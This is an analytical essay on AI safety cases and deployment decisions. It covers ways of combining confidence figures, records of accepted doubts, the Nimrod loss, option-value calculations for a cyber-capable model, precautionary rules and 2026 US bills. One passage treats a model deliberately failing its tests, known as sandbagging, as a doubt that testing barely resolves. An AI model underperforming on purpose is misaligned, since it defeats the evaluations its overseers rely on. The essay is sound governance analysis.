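| Unknown, so assume the worst | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All needed, and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each step depends on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest of the three | 90% |
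| Each supports the whole claim in an independent way | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The last row applies when a developer has, for example, both tested a program and analysed its code to show that it contains no unreachable instructions. If the tests leave 5% doubt and the analysis leaves 10%, the two together leave 0.5%, provided they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby treat independence as a side claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that claim. At 90% confidence in the side claim, overall confidence drops from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% the tests would have given alone.

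So three similar numbers can produce anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how somebody describes the relationship between them. The new method is more accurate than its predecessors if that description is right, but a developer who wants a high number can easily get one by choosing a favourable description. Reviewers should spend more time on the choice of row than on whether to give a subclaim 85% or 87%.

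The weighted average works if exactly one of several situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply it to hazards. In their example, a developer has 90% confidence of handling one hazard, 95% for another and 80% for remaining cases such as both at once, and the weighted average is 90.5%. But a system may meet all three situations over its lifetime. If the three judgments are independent, the chance that the developer is right about all of them is only 68%. A decision-maker who is given the 90.5% figure should ask whether it refers to handling one situation or all of them.

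The new method does not help the cyber case. Barrett and colleagues used illustrative figures of 48%, 81% and 56% for detecting an attack, updating the safety case and taking the model offline. Summing the doubts gives zero confidence, while multiplying the three figures gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and concluded that multiplying is exactly right here, because each step matters only if the previous one succeeded. The 99.3% requirement therefore still applies, even though the general method has been withdrawn.

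Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors either to leave accepted doubts out of the calculation as negligible or to give each one a number for their confidence that it will do no harm. Leaving a doubt out has the same effect as being certain that it is harmless, so anyone who reports an overall figure should attach a list of the doubts left out.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after the argument has passed its logical checks, and they sensibly limit its use to comparing arguments and finding weak points. They cite the *Challenger* disaster as a warning because managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold.

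### What to write down

A record of an accepted doubt should let someone who was not involved in the decision judge whether accepting it still makes sense. The Defeater Cards proposal is the most detailed template for this so far. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including why it was dismissed, what risk remains and which events should prompt another review.

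Suppose the developer of the cyber model fine-tunes some copies on known exploits, and they improve slightly on two of forty exercises. The developer wants to accept the remaining doubt. A useful record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Does the Defeater Card cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Affected claim | The model would not make attackers more effective at known kinds of attack | Yes |
| Severity | Minor, because unskilled attackers might save a little time | Yes |
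| Reason for acceptance | Free tools already solve both of the exercises on which the copies improved | Yes, as the rationale |
| Trigger for reopening | A fine-tuned copy solves an exercise that free tools cannot | Yes, under monitoring |
| Owner | The head of security, by name | No |
| Expiry | Six months, or the next version of the model if sooner | No |

The card's lack of a named owner is partly deliberate. Gohar and colleagues want it to list the expertise of the people who examined a doubt but, for privacy, not their identities. Anonymity is reasonable for reviewers, who may speak more freely without their names attached. It makes less sense for the person who accepts the risk, because that person must answer for the decision and be available when the trigger occurs.

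An expiry date is useful because triggers work only if somebody notices them. The reason for acceptance in the table is based on a comparison between the model and the free tools available on one particular day. If attackers find a better way to fine-tune the model and nobody notices, no trigger will prompt a review, but the entry will still lapse after six months and someone will have to make the argument again.

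Gohar and colleagues' own example shows how a full record can prevent premature acceptance by making clear that a doubt is not minor. On their card for the drone whose sensors disagree, they rate the severity as moderate to high because the drone was late to take evasive action on two of eight test flights. They also note that the drone might still miss another aircraft after the proposed fix.

### The Nimrod safety case

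On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. A hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official review, published in 2009.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work was done retrospectively between 2001 and 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Haddon-Cave review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

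The review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, which covered a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was in both. Even so, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off.

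The hazard that probably killed the crew, H73, was therefore already on a list. In Assurance 2.0 terms it was an open defeater, but the people who signed treated it as resolved. Accepting it as a residual doubt would have required several things that did not happen.

Before accepting hazard H73, someone would have had to assess it, because nobody can compare an unclassified hazard with a threshold. A fire that could destroy the aircraft would have counted as significant unless good evidence showed it was extremely unlikely. An honest attempt to accept H73 might well have led engineers to change the aircraft.

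The people signing would also have had to know what they were accepting. Bloomfield and Rushby require a conscious judgment, and nobody can consciously accept a hazard while believing that the work on it is complete. Even a crude count of eliminated hazards would have helped. With 40% of the hazards open, BAE Systems could have reported at most 60% as eliminated, and would have found it hard to present the work as finished. The count would not have shown that H73 was among the remaining hazards, but it would have given the project team a reason to ask for a list of them.

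Finally, an acceptance would have needed to specify what would reopen it. In November 2004 a hot-air duct of the kind H73 covered ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Nimrod Review said this should have been a "wake up call". If an owner had accepted H73 because the ducts were sound, the rupture would have contradicted the stated reason, and the owner would have had to reconsider almost two years before the fire.

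Nobody can be sure that any of this would have saved XV230. BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Better forms would not have been enough, because the review also found errors in how BAE Systems had categorised risks, and a completed entry for H73 could have been wrong. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says the review's wider complaint was about a culture of "paper safety", in which documents take the place of engineering.

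Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, blames deeper organisational and management causes. The review had found that managing airworthiness had become a part-time duty and that technical skills had been lost. Recording an owner for H73 would have helped only if that person had the time and knowledge to investigate the hazard and the authority to ground the aircraft.

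## Weighing an open doubt by expected harm and the value of waiting

Anyone who accepts a residual doubt needs a threshold for tolerable risk. One way to set it is to compare the expected consequences of the available options. An open doubt then blocks deployment only if deploying despite it has worse expected consequences than some alternative, such as investigating first, releasing with monitoring or not releasing at all.

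### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should be very confident before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

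One objection is that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is that number, so the same problem arises. His reply is partly convincing, because somebody has to decide how many experiments to run before reporting a figure. But an assessor who reports "probably between 0.1% and 2%" leaves much more of the decision to others than one who reports "safe".

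Isaac Levi, another philosopher, objected that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only the second requires value judgments. Deployment is a decision about how to act, so the rule still applies to it even if Levi is right. The rule also suggests that engineers who write "safe enough" in a safety case are making a value judgment on behalf of everyone the system might harm.

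### When waiting beats releasing

Suppose the developer of the cyber model has released it without fine-tuning and is deciding whether to add that feature. The open doubt is that fine-tuned copies might greatly help attackers. Five quantities matter, with the amounts in millions of dollars:

- p is the chance that the doubt is correct.
- L is the loss if it is correct, here 1,000.
- B is the benefit of adding the feature, here 10.
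- d is the cost of delay, here 2.
- c is the cost of an investigation that settles the matter, here 1.

Never adding the feature is worth 0. Adding it now is worth

B − pL

If the developer waits and investigates, it adds the feature only if the doubt turns out to be wrong, which has probability 1 − p. It then gets the benefit late, and it pays for the investigation either way. Waiting is therefore worth

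(1 − p)(B − d) − c

Releasing now beats never releasing if p is below B/L, or 1%. This is Rudner's point in numbers, because if the possible loss were only 20, the developer could tolerate a 50% chance of being wrong. Waiting beats releasing now if

p(L − B) > (1 − p)d + c

The left side is the loss that waiting avoids when the doubt is correct, minus the benefit it gives up. The right side is the loss from a needless delay when the doubt is wrong, plus the cost of the investigation. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice when p exceeds 3/992, or about 0.3%.

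So if p is between 0.3% and 1%, releasing now is a mistake even though its expected value is positive. A decision-maker who only asks whether the benefits exceed the risks will miss this, because in that range they do.

The developer might also release the feature immediately and monitor how customers use it. Suppose monitoring costs 1 and leaves 30% of the loss. If p is 0.5%, the options compare as follows:

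| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | | 0 |
| Release now | 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 | 5 |
| Wait and investigate | 0.995 × 8 − 1 | 7.0 |
| Release with monitoring | 10 − 1 − 0.3 × 0.005 × 1,000 | 7.5 |

Monitored release comes out ahead here, but not by much. If monitoring left 41% of the loss instead of 30%, waiting would be about as good. That share depends on how quickly the developer can notice and stop abuse, and a developer eager to release has an incentive to underestimate it.

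The best option changes as the doubt becomes more likely to be correct:

| Chance that the doubt is correct | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14% | Release now |
| 0.14% to 0.68% | Release with monitoring |
| 0.68% to 87.5% | Wait and investigate |
| Above 87.5% | Never release |

Waiting is best over such a wide range because the investigation requires few resources and always gives the right answer, which is true of few real investigations.

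### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer drops the feature if the doubt is correct. The developer might instead find a fix, such as screening customers' training data, and recover some of the benefit, which makes waiting more attractive.

The formula also treats the harm from delay as fixed, but that harm can grow while people wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but warming continues in the meantime and may itself be irreversible. Similarly, if defenders need the fine-tuned model to repair their software, attackers can exploit the unrepaired weaknesses during the delay.

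The formula deals with one doubt at a time. Small doubts add up, as the minor doubts in Assurance 2.0 do, so the decision-maker should apply the formula to all open doubts together.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists developed the general theory behind the waiting rule while studying land use. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry considered irreversible projects whose future costs and benefits are uncertain. A landowner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it cannot be undone.

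In the OECD's example, the forest may turn out to be very valuable, perhaps because of genetic information in its species. An owner who waits can learn its value before choosing what to do. If the forest is valuable, preserving it yields 320 and clearing it late yields 140. If it is not, clearing it late yields 140 and preserving it yields 60. Clearing the forest immediately is justified only if it yields more than waiting. This is a stricter test than beating permanent preservation, because an owner who waits can still clear the forest if it proves not to be valuable.

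Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of keeping the choice open as a difference:

option value = E[value of the best choice after learning] − value of the best choice without learning

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information and make the same choice as before. This holds whether or not they dislike risk.

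In the fine-tuning example, suppose the developer has already waited and p is 0.5%. If it has learned whether the doubt is correct, its expected value is 0.995 × 8, or 7.96. If it has learned nothing, its best choice is still to release, which is worth 8 − 5, or 3. The option value is the difference, 4.96. The delay and the investigation together subtract 3, so waiting is worthwhile.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says that companies should likewise make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

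A developer gives up more flexibility by deploying early if it publishes the weights than if it runs the model on its own computers, where it can still switch off fine-tuning later. Economists later found that the case for delay applies less generally when people can choose how much to invest, rather than only whether to invest. A developer that can release to a few customers at a time often has that choice.

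### When investigation cannot settle the doubt

Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something. Fisher and the OECD both say that postponing a decision without learning anything gains nothing. In the example, a developer that waits, pays for an investigation and learns nothing ends up with 2 instead of 5.

Most investigations fall in between. Suppose an investigation settles the doubt with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing. With p at 0.5%, waiting is worth 2 + 4.96q, which beats immediate release only if q is above about 60%. A developer should therefore ask how likely an investigation is to give a clear answer before using it as a reason to wait.

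An investigation can produce plenty of data and still be nearly useless, as the sandbagging example shows. With the failure rates used earlier, 80% for a dangerous model and 95% for a harmless one, a failed set of exercises lowers p only from 0.5% to 0.42%, so the developer has delayed deployment and is almost as uncertain as before.

Some doubts can only be settled by using the system. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann and Fisher, 1985) points out that the original argument for delaying land development assumed that information would arrive either way. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means scaling the technology up and seeing what happens. Learning by doing is risky because the harm may be irreversible by the time anybody notices it.

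A small trial is often a reasonable compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a middle option between deploying and waiting, in which the company spends a limited amount to learn more and can still abandon the project. The developer of the cyber model could offer fine-tuning to the twenty vetted companies and study the results. The trial is worth running only if some result would make the developer cancel the wider release. It may also reveal little about attackers, since the vetting is meant to keep them out.

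Delay can still help with a doubt that nobody can settle, if researchers use the time to make the system safer. Gan (2026) models this for AI development as a whole in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay, when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

In Gan's main scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without protection, so researchers need to halve the risk almost six times. That takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, and development may last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the time limit. The figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are more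 useful for illustrating the problem than for predicting an outcome. Still, they show that an argument for more time is incomplete without an account of what that time will achieve.

### When the probability is a guess

The most common objection to this approach is that nobody knows p. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, and a figure such as 0.5% can make a guess look like a measurement.

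However, the decision-maker often doesn't need an exact figure. If reviewers put the chance that the fine-tuning doubt is correct anywhere between 1% and 50%, the best option is still to wait and investigate. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 2%, any of three options could be best, depending on the estimate. Reviewers can therefore use the calculation to identify which disagreements would change the decision. Even if they can't put a probability on a doubt, waiting may help them estimate one, as the OECD notes. If it doesn't, they may need a precautionary rule that works without probabilities.

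Analysts can also easily spend too much effort on the option value of waiting and too little on the other numbers. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value supported more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For AI, a tenfold error in estimating the possible loss will usually matter more than any refinement of the formula for option value.

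### When other people bear the loss

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a developer may count only its own. Suppose the developer receives the whole benefit of 10 but would bear only a tenth of the loss. If p is 2%, releasing now has an expected value of −10 for society and +8 for the developer, while waiting is worth about 6.8 to both. The developer therefore prefers to release, and it has calculated correctly given the gains and losses it counts.

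Economic models of AI regulation often begin with this problem. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, the developer counts only a fraction of the harm that an unsafe technology would cause. A developer may also ignore benefits to other people, which would bias it against release. But when the possible loss is a hundred times the benefit, ignoring part of the loss is likely to matter more.

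The objection is a good reason not to leave the calculation to the developer alone, but a weaker reason to abandon it, because a regulator could use the same formula and count the whole loss. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that society does at least as well under the cap, on average, as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly using its own information. This holds whatever else the developer knows, and for a wide range of biases in its preferences. The developer can still go more slowly than the cap allows if it learns something worrying. The result depends on the regulator being able to enforce the cap and knowing how to value the outcomes, which may be the harder problems in practice.

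### When the possible loss is enormous

If L is a trillion dollars instead of a billion, waiting is better than immediate release once p exceeds about three in a million. Even a very good investigation may not be enough to justify release. Suppose p is 0.5% and the investigation wrongly clears a dangerous system one time in a hundred. After a clean result, the developer would still face an expected loss of about $50 million for a benefit of $8 million, so it should not release the system.

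A guess about an extreme outcome can therefore determine the result, and it can favor release as well as delay. Someone who believes that AI will soon cure most diseases can enter a benefit large enough to justify almost any release.

One reply is to keep extreme risks out of the sum. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the value of AI services separately. Under one policy, the risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Readers can then decide whether an 8% risk of catastrophe is tolerable, whereas a single total would hide that risk.

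A decision-maker could set a limit on the chance of catastrophe and use expected harm only to choose among the options below that limit. I think this is better than assigning a number to the harm of a catastrophe, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% risk per company per month. Per hour, that is more than ten thousand times the rate aviation guidance allows for catastrophic failures.

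### When competitors will release anyway

Developers often argue that delay does more harm than it seems to because their rivals will not wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer commits to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others do, although it says this situation has not yet arisen.

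Competition can increase the loss from delay, d. If d rises from 2 to 6, the threshold for waiting rather than releasing immediately rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a developer facing a 0.5% doubt should no longer wait. Competition can also reduce L, the loss that a release adds. If attackers could do 80% of the damage with a rival's model anyway, L falls from 1,000 to 200, and the threshold for waiting becomes about 1.6%.

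Both changes are easy to exaggerate. If customers switch to a rival's equally good product, the developer loses revenue but society loses little, so most of that revenue does not belong in d. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the world is less safe when a careful developer falls behind. That may be true, but it is hard to measure, and most developers probably consider themselves careful.

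Two rivals can also both use the argument to justify release. Suppose two developers each face a 1% doubt, and each treats 80% of the loss as unavoidable because it expects the other to release. Both release, although each would have preferred to wait if it could have relied on the other to wait too.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the problem is real but warn that a developer allowed to relax its safeguards because of rivals has an incentive to understate the risk it adds. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

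Some conditions make the argument harder to abuse. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to proceed. It also promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

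Whether a rival's release makes delay pointless also depends on who can get the rival's model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares ways of releasing a model that both attackers and defenders could use. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. Withholding the model then delays defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. But it also stops opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, so it can still be the right choice.

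Giving defenders early access helps only if they act quickly. With Commey's baseline figures, a one-year head start gives defenders about a 70% chance of putting protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, the chance falls to 11%.

Commey's overall ranking of release policies depends heavily on the assumptions. Restricting access is best in about 8% of cases when the inputs vary over narrow ranges and in 32% when they vary over wide ones. A developer that cites competition as a reason not to wait should therefore name the attackers who already have a substitute and give evidence that it is good enough for the attack in question.

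## Blocking deployment as a precaution

A decision-maker blocks a deployment as a precaution when nobody has ruled out serious harm, even though nobody has shown that the harm is likely. This lets them decide without even a rough estimate of the harm's probability, which they would need to calculate expected harm. Reviewers of a new kind of system may disagree about that probability by more than a factor of a thousand.

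A precautionary rule depends on how bad the harm could be and on who has the burden of proof. Unlike the rule that every credible doubt needs an answer, it would probably allow the release of a model that might reveal customers' birthdays. It would block one that might help attackers shut down a power grid, even if the developer had written no safety case.

A burden of proof sets who has to produce evidence, what standard the evidence has to reach, and who loses if it falls short. The last of these matters most for open doubts, because inconclusive evidence keeps a doubt open.

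American drug law shows how much this default can matter. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no evidence of birth defects at that point, but she found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in countries where it was on sale. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

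### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle doesn't specify which measure to take, so a developer that responded to an unproven doubt by monitoring a model, but still released it, would have complied.

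The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, says that an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. Applied literally to AI, that standard would block every frontier model, since nobody fully understands the effects of any of them. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity but does not specify how much proof is enough.

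Supporters and opponents of precaution are often arguing about different principles, because supporters defend something like the Rio Declaration while opponents attack something like the Charter. A workable rule for deployment must specify how much evidence of danger puts the burden of proof on the developer, and how much evidence of safety then meets it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is close to the weak version. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives government bodies the power to check. California therefore acted before it was certain, but mainly to collect evidence for later decisions.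 New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### Why the developer might have to prove safety

Some losses cannot be undone, which is a reason to wait when waiting brings new information. Supporters of precaution add that societies usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, and that this method fails if an accident is too large to recover from.

Another argument is that probability estimates can differ too much for a calculation of expected harm to help. Nobody has a record of similar cases for estimating the chance that a model is deliberately failing its tests, so one reviewer might say one in a million and another one in ten. Each reviewer's calculation would then support the answer they started with.

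The developer also controls most of the evidence. It chooses the tests, runs them and keeps the logs. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do. If the government has to prove danger, a developer gains by not looking for it. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to look, because it can't launch without the evidence.

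The argument that developers control the evidence is the most useful in practice, because it applies even when the possible harm is well short of a catastrophe. But a developer that has to prove safety will look for tests its model can pass, so giving it the burden of proof improves the evidence only if someone else can choose tests too. The coalition therefore asks for mandatory, independent audits.

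### Maximin and when to use it

The simplest rule for deciding without probabilities is maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Using the earlier figures for adding fine-tuning to the cyber model, in millions of dollars, the options look like this:

| Option | If the doubt is wrong | If the doubt is correct | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
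| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and investigate | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Release with monitoring | 9 | −291 | −291 |
| Release now | 10 | −990 | −990 |

Under maximin, the developer should never release. It should not even investigate, because it might spend $1 million and learn that the feature is dangerous. That is absurdly cautious, and the economist John Harsanyi made the same complaint about maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay.

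The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, accepts that maximin is a bad general rule and asks when it is reasonable. Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and adds a requirement that the threats be realistic:

- The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities, or good reason to discount what they have.
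- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic possibilities.

Harsanyi's traveller fails two of the test's conditions, because the chance of a plane crash is well known and the better job matters a great deal. The fine-tuning doubt comes closer to meeting the conditions, since reviewers may have no reliable probability and the route to harm is realistic. Whether the loss is unacceptable depends on its size, because a society can recover from $1 billion of damage but perhaps not from several power grids collapsing at once. The conditions give no reason to refuse deployment permanently rather than investigate, because any large developer could accept losing $1 million.

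The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases cares very much about gains above the minimum. But under a temporary block, people lose only the benefits of having this model during the delay, which may be small if they already have one nearly as good. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a pause more easily than a ban. They also leave a lot to judgment, since people can dispute what counts as "reliable", "unacceptable" or "realistic", though they can argue about each of these more productively than about precaution in general.

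### When refusing is dangerous too

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries risks. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that demands more tests of a drug may leave patients untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, often those of new technology, and overlook the rest.

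The objection applies to the table above. Suppose that without the fine-tuned model, hospitals might fail to find a weakness that attackers then use to cause $1.2 billion of damage. The worst outcome of never releasing is now −1,200, and the worst outcome of waiting is about as bad, because the attack could come during the delay. Under maximin, the best choice becomes releasing with monitoring, whose worst outcome is still −291. Adding one disaster reversed the advice, so the result depends largely on which disasters the analyst chooses to list.

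Daniel Steel (2015) replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a precaution has to be proportional, which means meeting tests of consistency and efficiency. A precaution fails the consistency test, and so is not justified, if the same version of the principle, with the same standards of evidence and harm, would also forbid it. Under the efficiency test, decision-makers should prefer the precautions with the lowest costs among those that pass the consistency test.

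For the cyber model, consistency means holding the hospital attack and the attack using a fine-tuned copy to the same standard of evidence. If reviewers accept a credible mechanism as enough for one, they must accept it for the other. They may then find that the hospitals can use existing tools, in which case refusing release carries no comparable danger and Sunstein's dilemma does not arise. If the hospitals do need the model, a complete refusal fails the consistency test. Efficiency would then favour something like access for vetted defenders, which stops most of the misuse with fewer downsides than a complete refusal.

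Steel's reply does not resolve cases where both releasing and withholding a model could plausibly lead to catastrophe and no middle option avoids both. In those cases, a consistent precautionary principle does not determine which to choose. Decision-makers would have to compare the two dangers, which brings back the probabilities they were trying to do without. Sunstein accepts special measures against catastrophic risks even when nobody can assign probabilities, so he and Steel disagree less than it first appears.

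### Harms that anyone can imagine

A critic could also claim that some sentence the model might write would cause worldwide riots. That harm would be enormous, and nobody can prove it impossible. A rule that blocked any action that could conceivably lead to disaster would block every action, including precautions.

The usual reply is to require that a threat be minimally plausible before it counts. Steel requires a scientifically credible account of how the harm could happen, which is a much weaker requirement than evidence that it probably will. The fine-tuning doubt meets this standard because collections of working exploits exist, customers could train the model on them, and models generally improve at tasks they train on, whereas the riot story has no comparable mechanism.

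A precautionary rule that applies only when someone can describe a plausible mechanism for harm gives little protection against new kinds of attack, which are among the surprises that make some people want precaution. A regulator could partly make up for this by treating a large jump in general capability as grounds for more testing, even if no one can say what disaster it might cause.

### The victims of delay

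People who die waiting for a useful drug are much harder to count than those harmed by a drug like thalidomide, so a regulator usually gets more blame for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law, which also made companies prove that their drugs worked, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused.

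Delaying an AI system can also hurt people, particularly defenders who need the model to repair their software. This is a strong reason to limit how long a block lasts and to specify the evidence that would end it. It is a weaker reason to give up blocking, because the harm from a few weeks' delay is usually bounded and the harm from a dangerous release may not be.

The United States has already tried something like this. The Center for American Progress argues that the country has licensing in practice, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners. On July 8, 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. Other customers had to wait, but the vetted partners had access throughout.

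### Who would have to prove what under the 2026 proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

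Anthropic's draft bill was much more permissive. It allowed the government to block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers before Politico published it on October 16.

| Proposal | Before release | If the evidence is unclear | Status in early December 2026 |
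|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government has to approve the model | The developer has no approval and cannot release | Sen. Adam Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model, which must meet federal standards | It depends on how the standards are written; the Commerce Secretary can also block | Discussion draft, published December 2 |
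| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate the model, with no binding federal standards | The government probably has to make the case for blocking | Rep. Lori Trahan's bill, without its original Republican co-lead |
| Leaked Anthropic draft | No approval needed | The model can go ahead | Never introduced; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

None of these is law. The dates for the MONITOR and SAFE AI texts come from the sponsors' announcements, which Targeted News Service reprinted.

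The MONITOR Act is the only one of the four that clearly sets the default against release. Hashim and his co-authors describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. How precautionary it would be depends on what the regulator accepts as proof. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends licensing private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. If so, requiring conclusive tests would amount to a ban, and the regulator could approve a system only by relying on judgment.

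Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, partly because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external use. This directly addresses the problem that developers control the evidence. Rep. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

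But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then the government would mainly have an emergency power to halt models, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop those that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During that time the burden would fall mostly on the government, and a doubt like the one about fine-tuning would rarely be enough to block a release.

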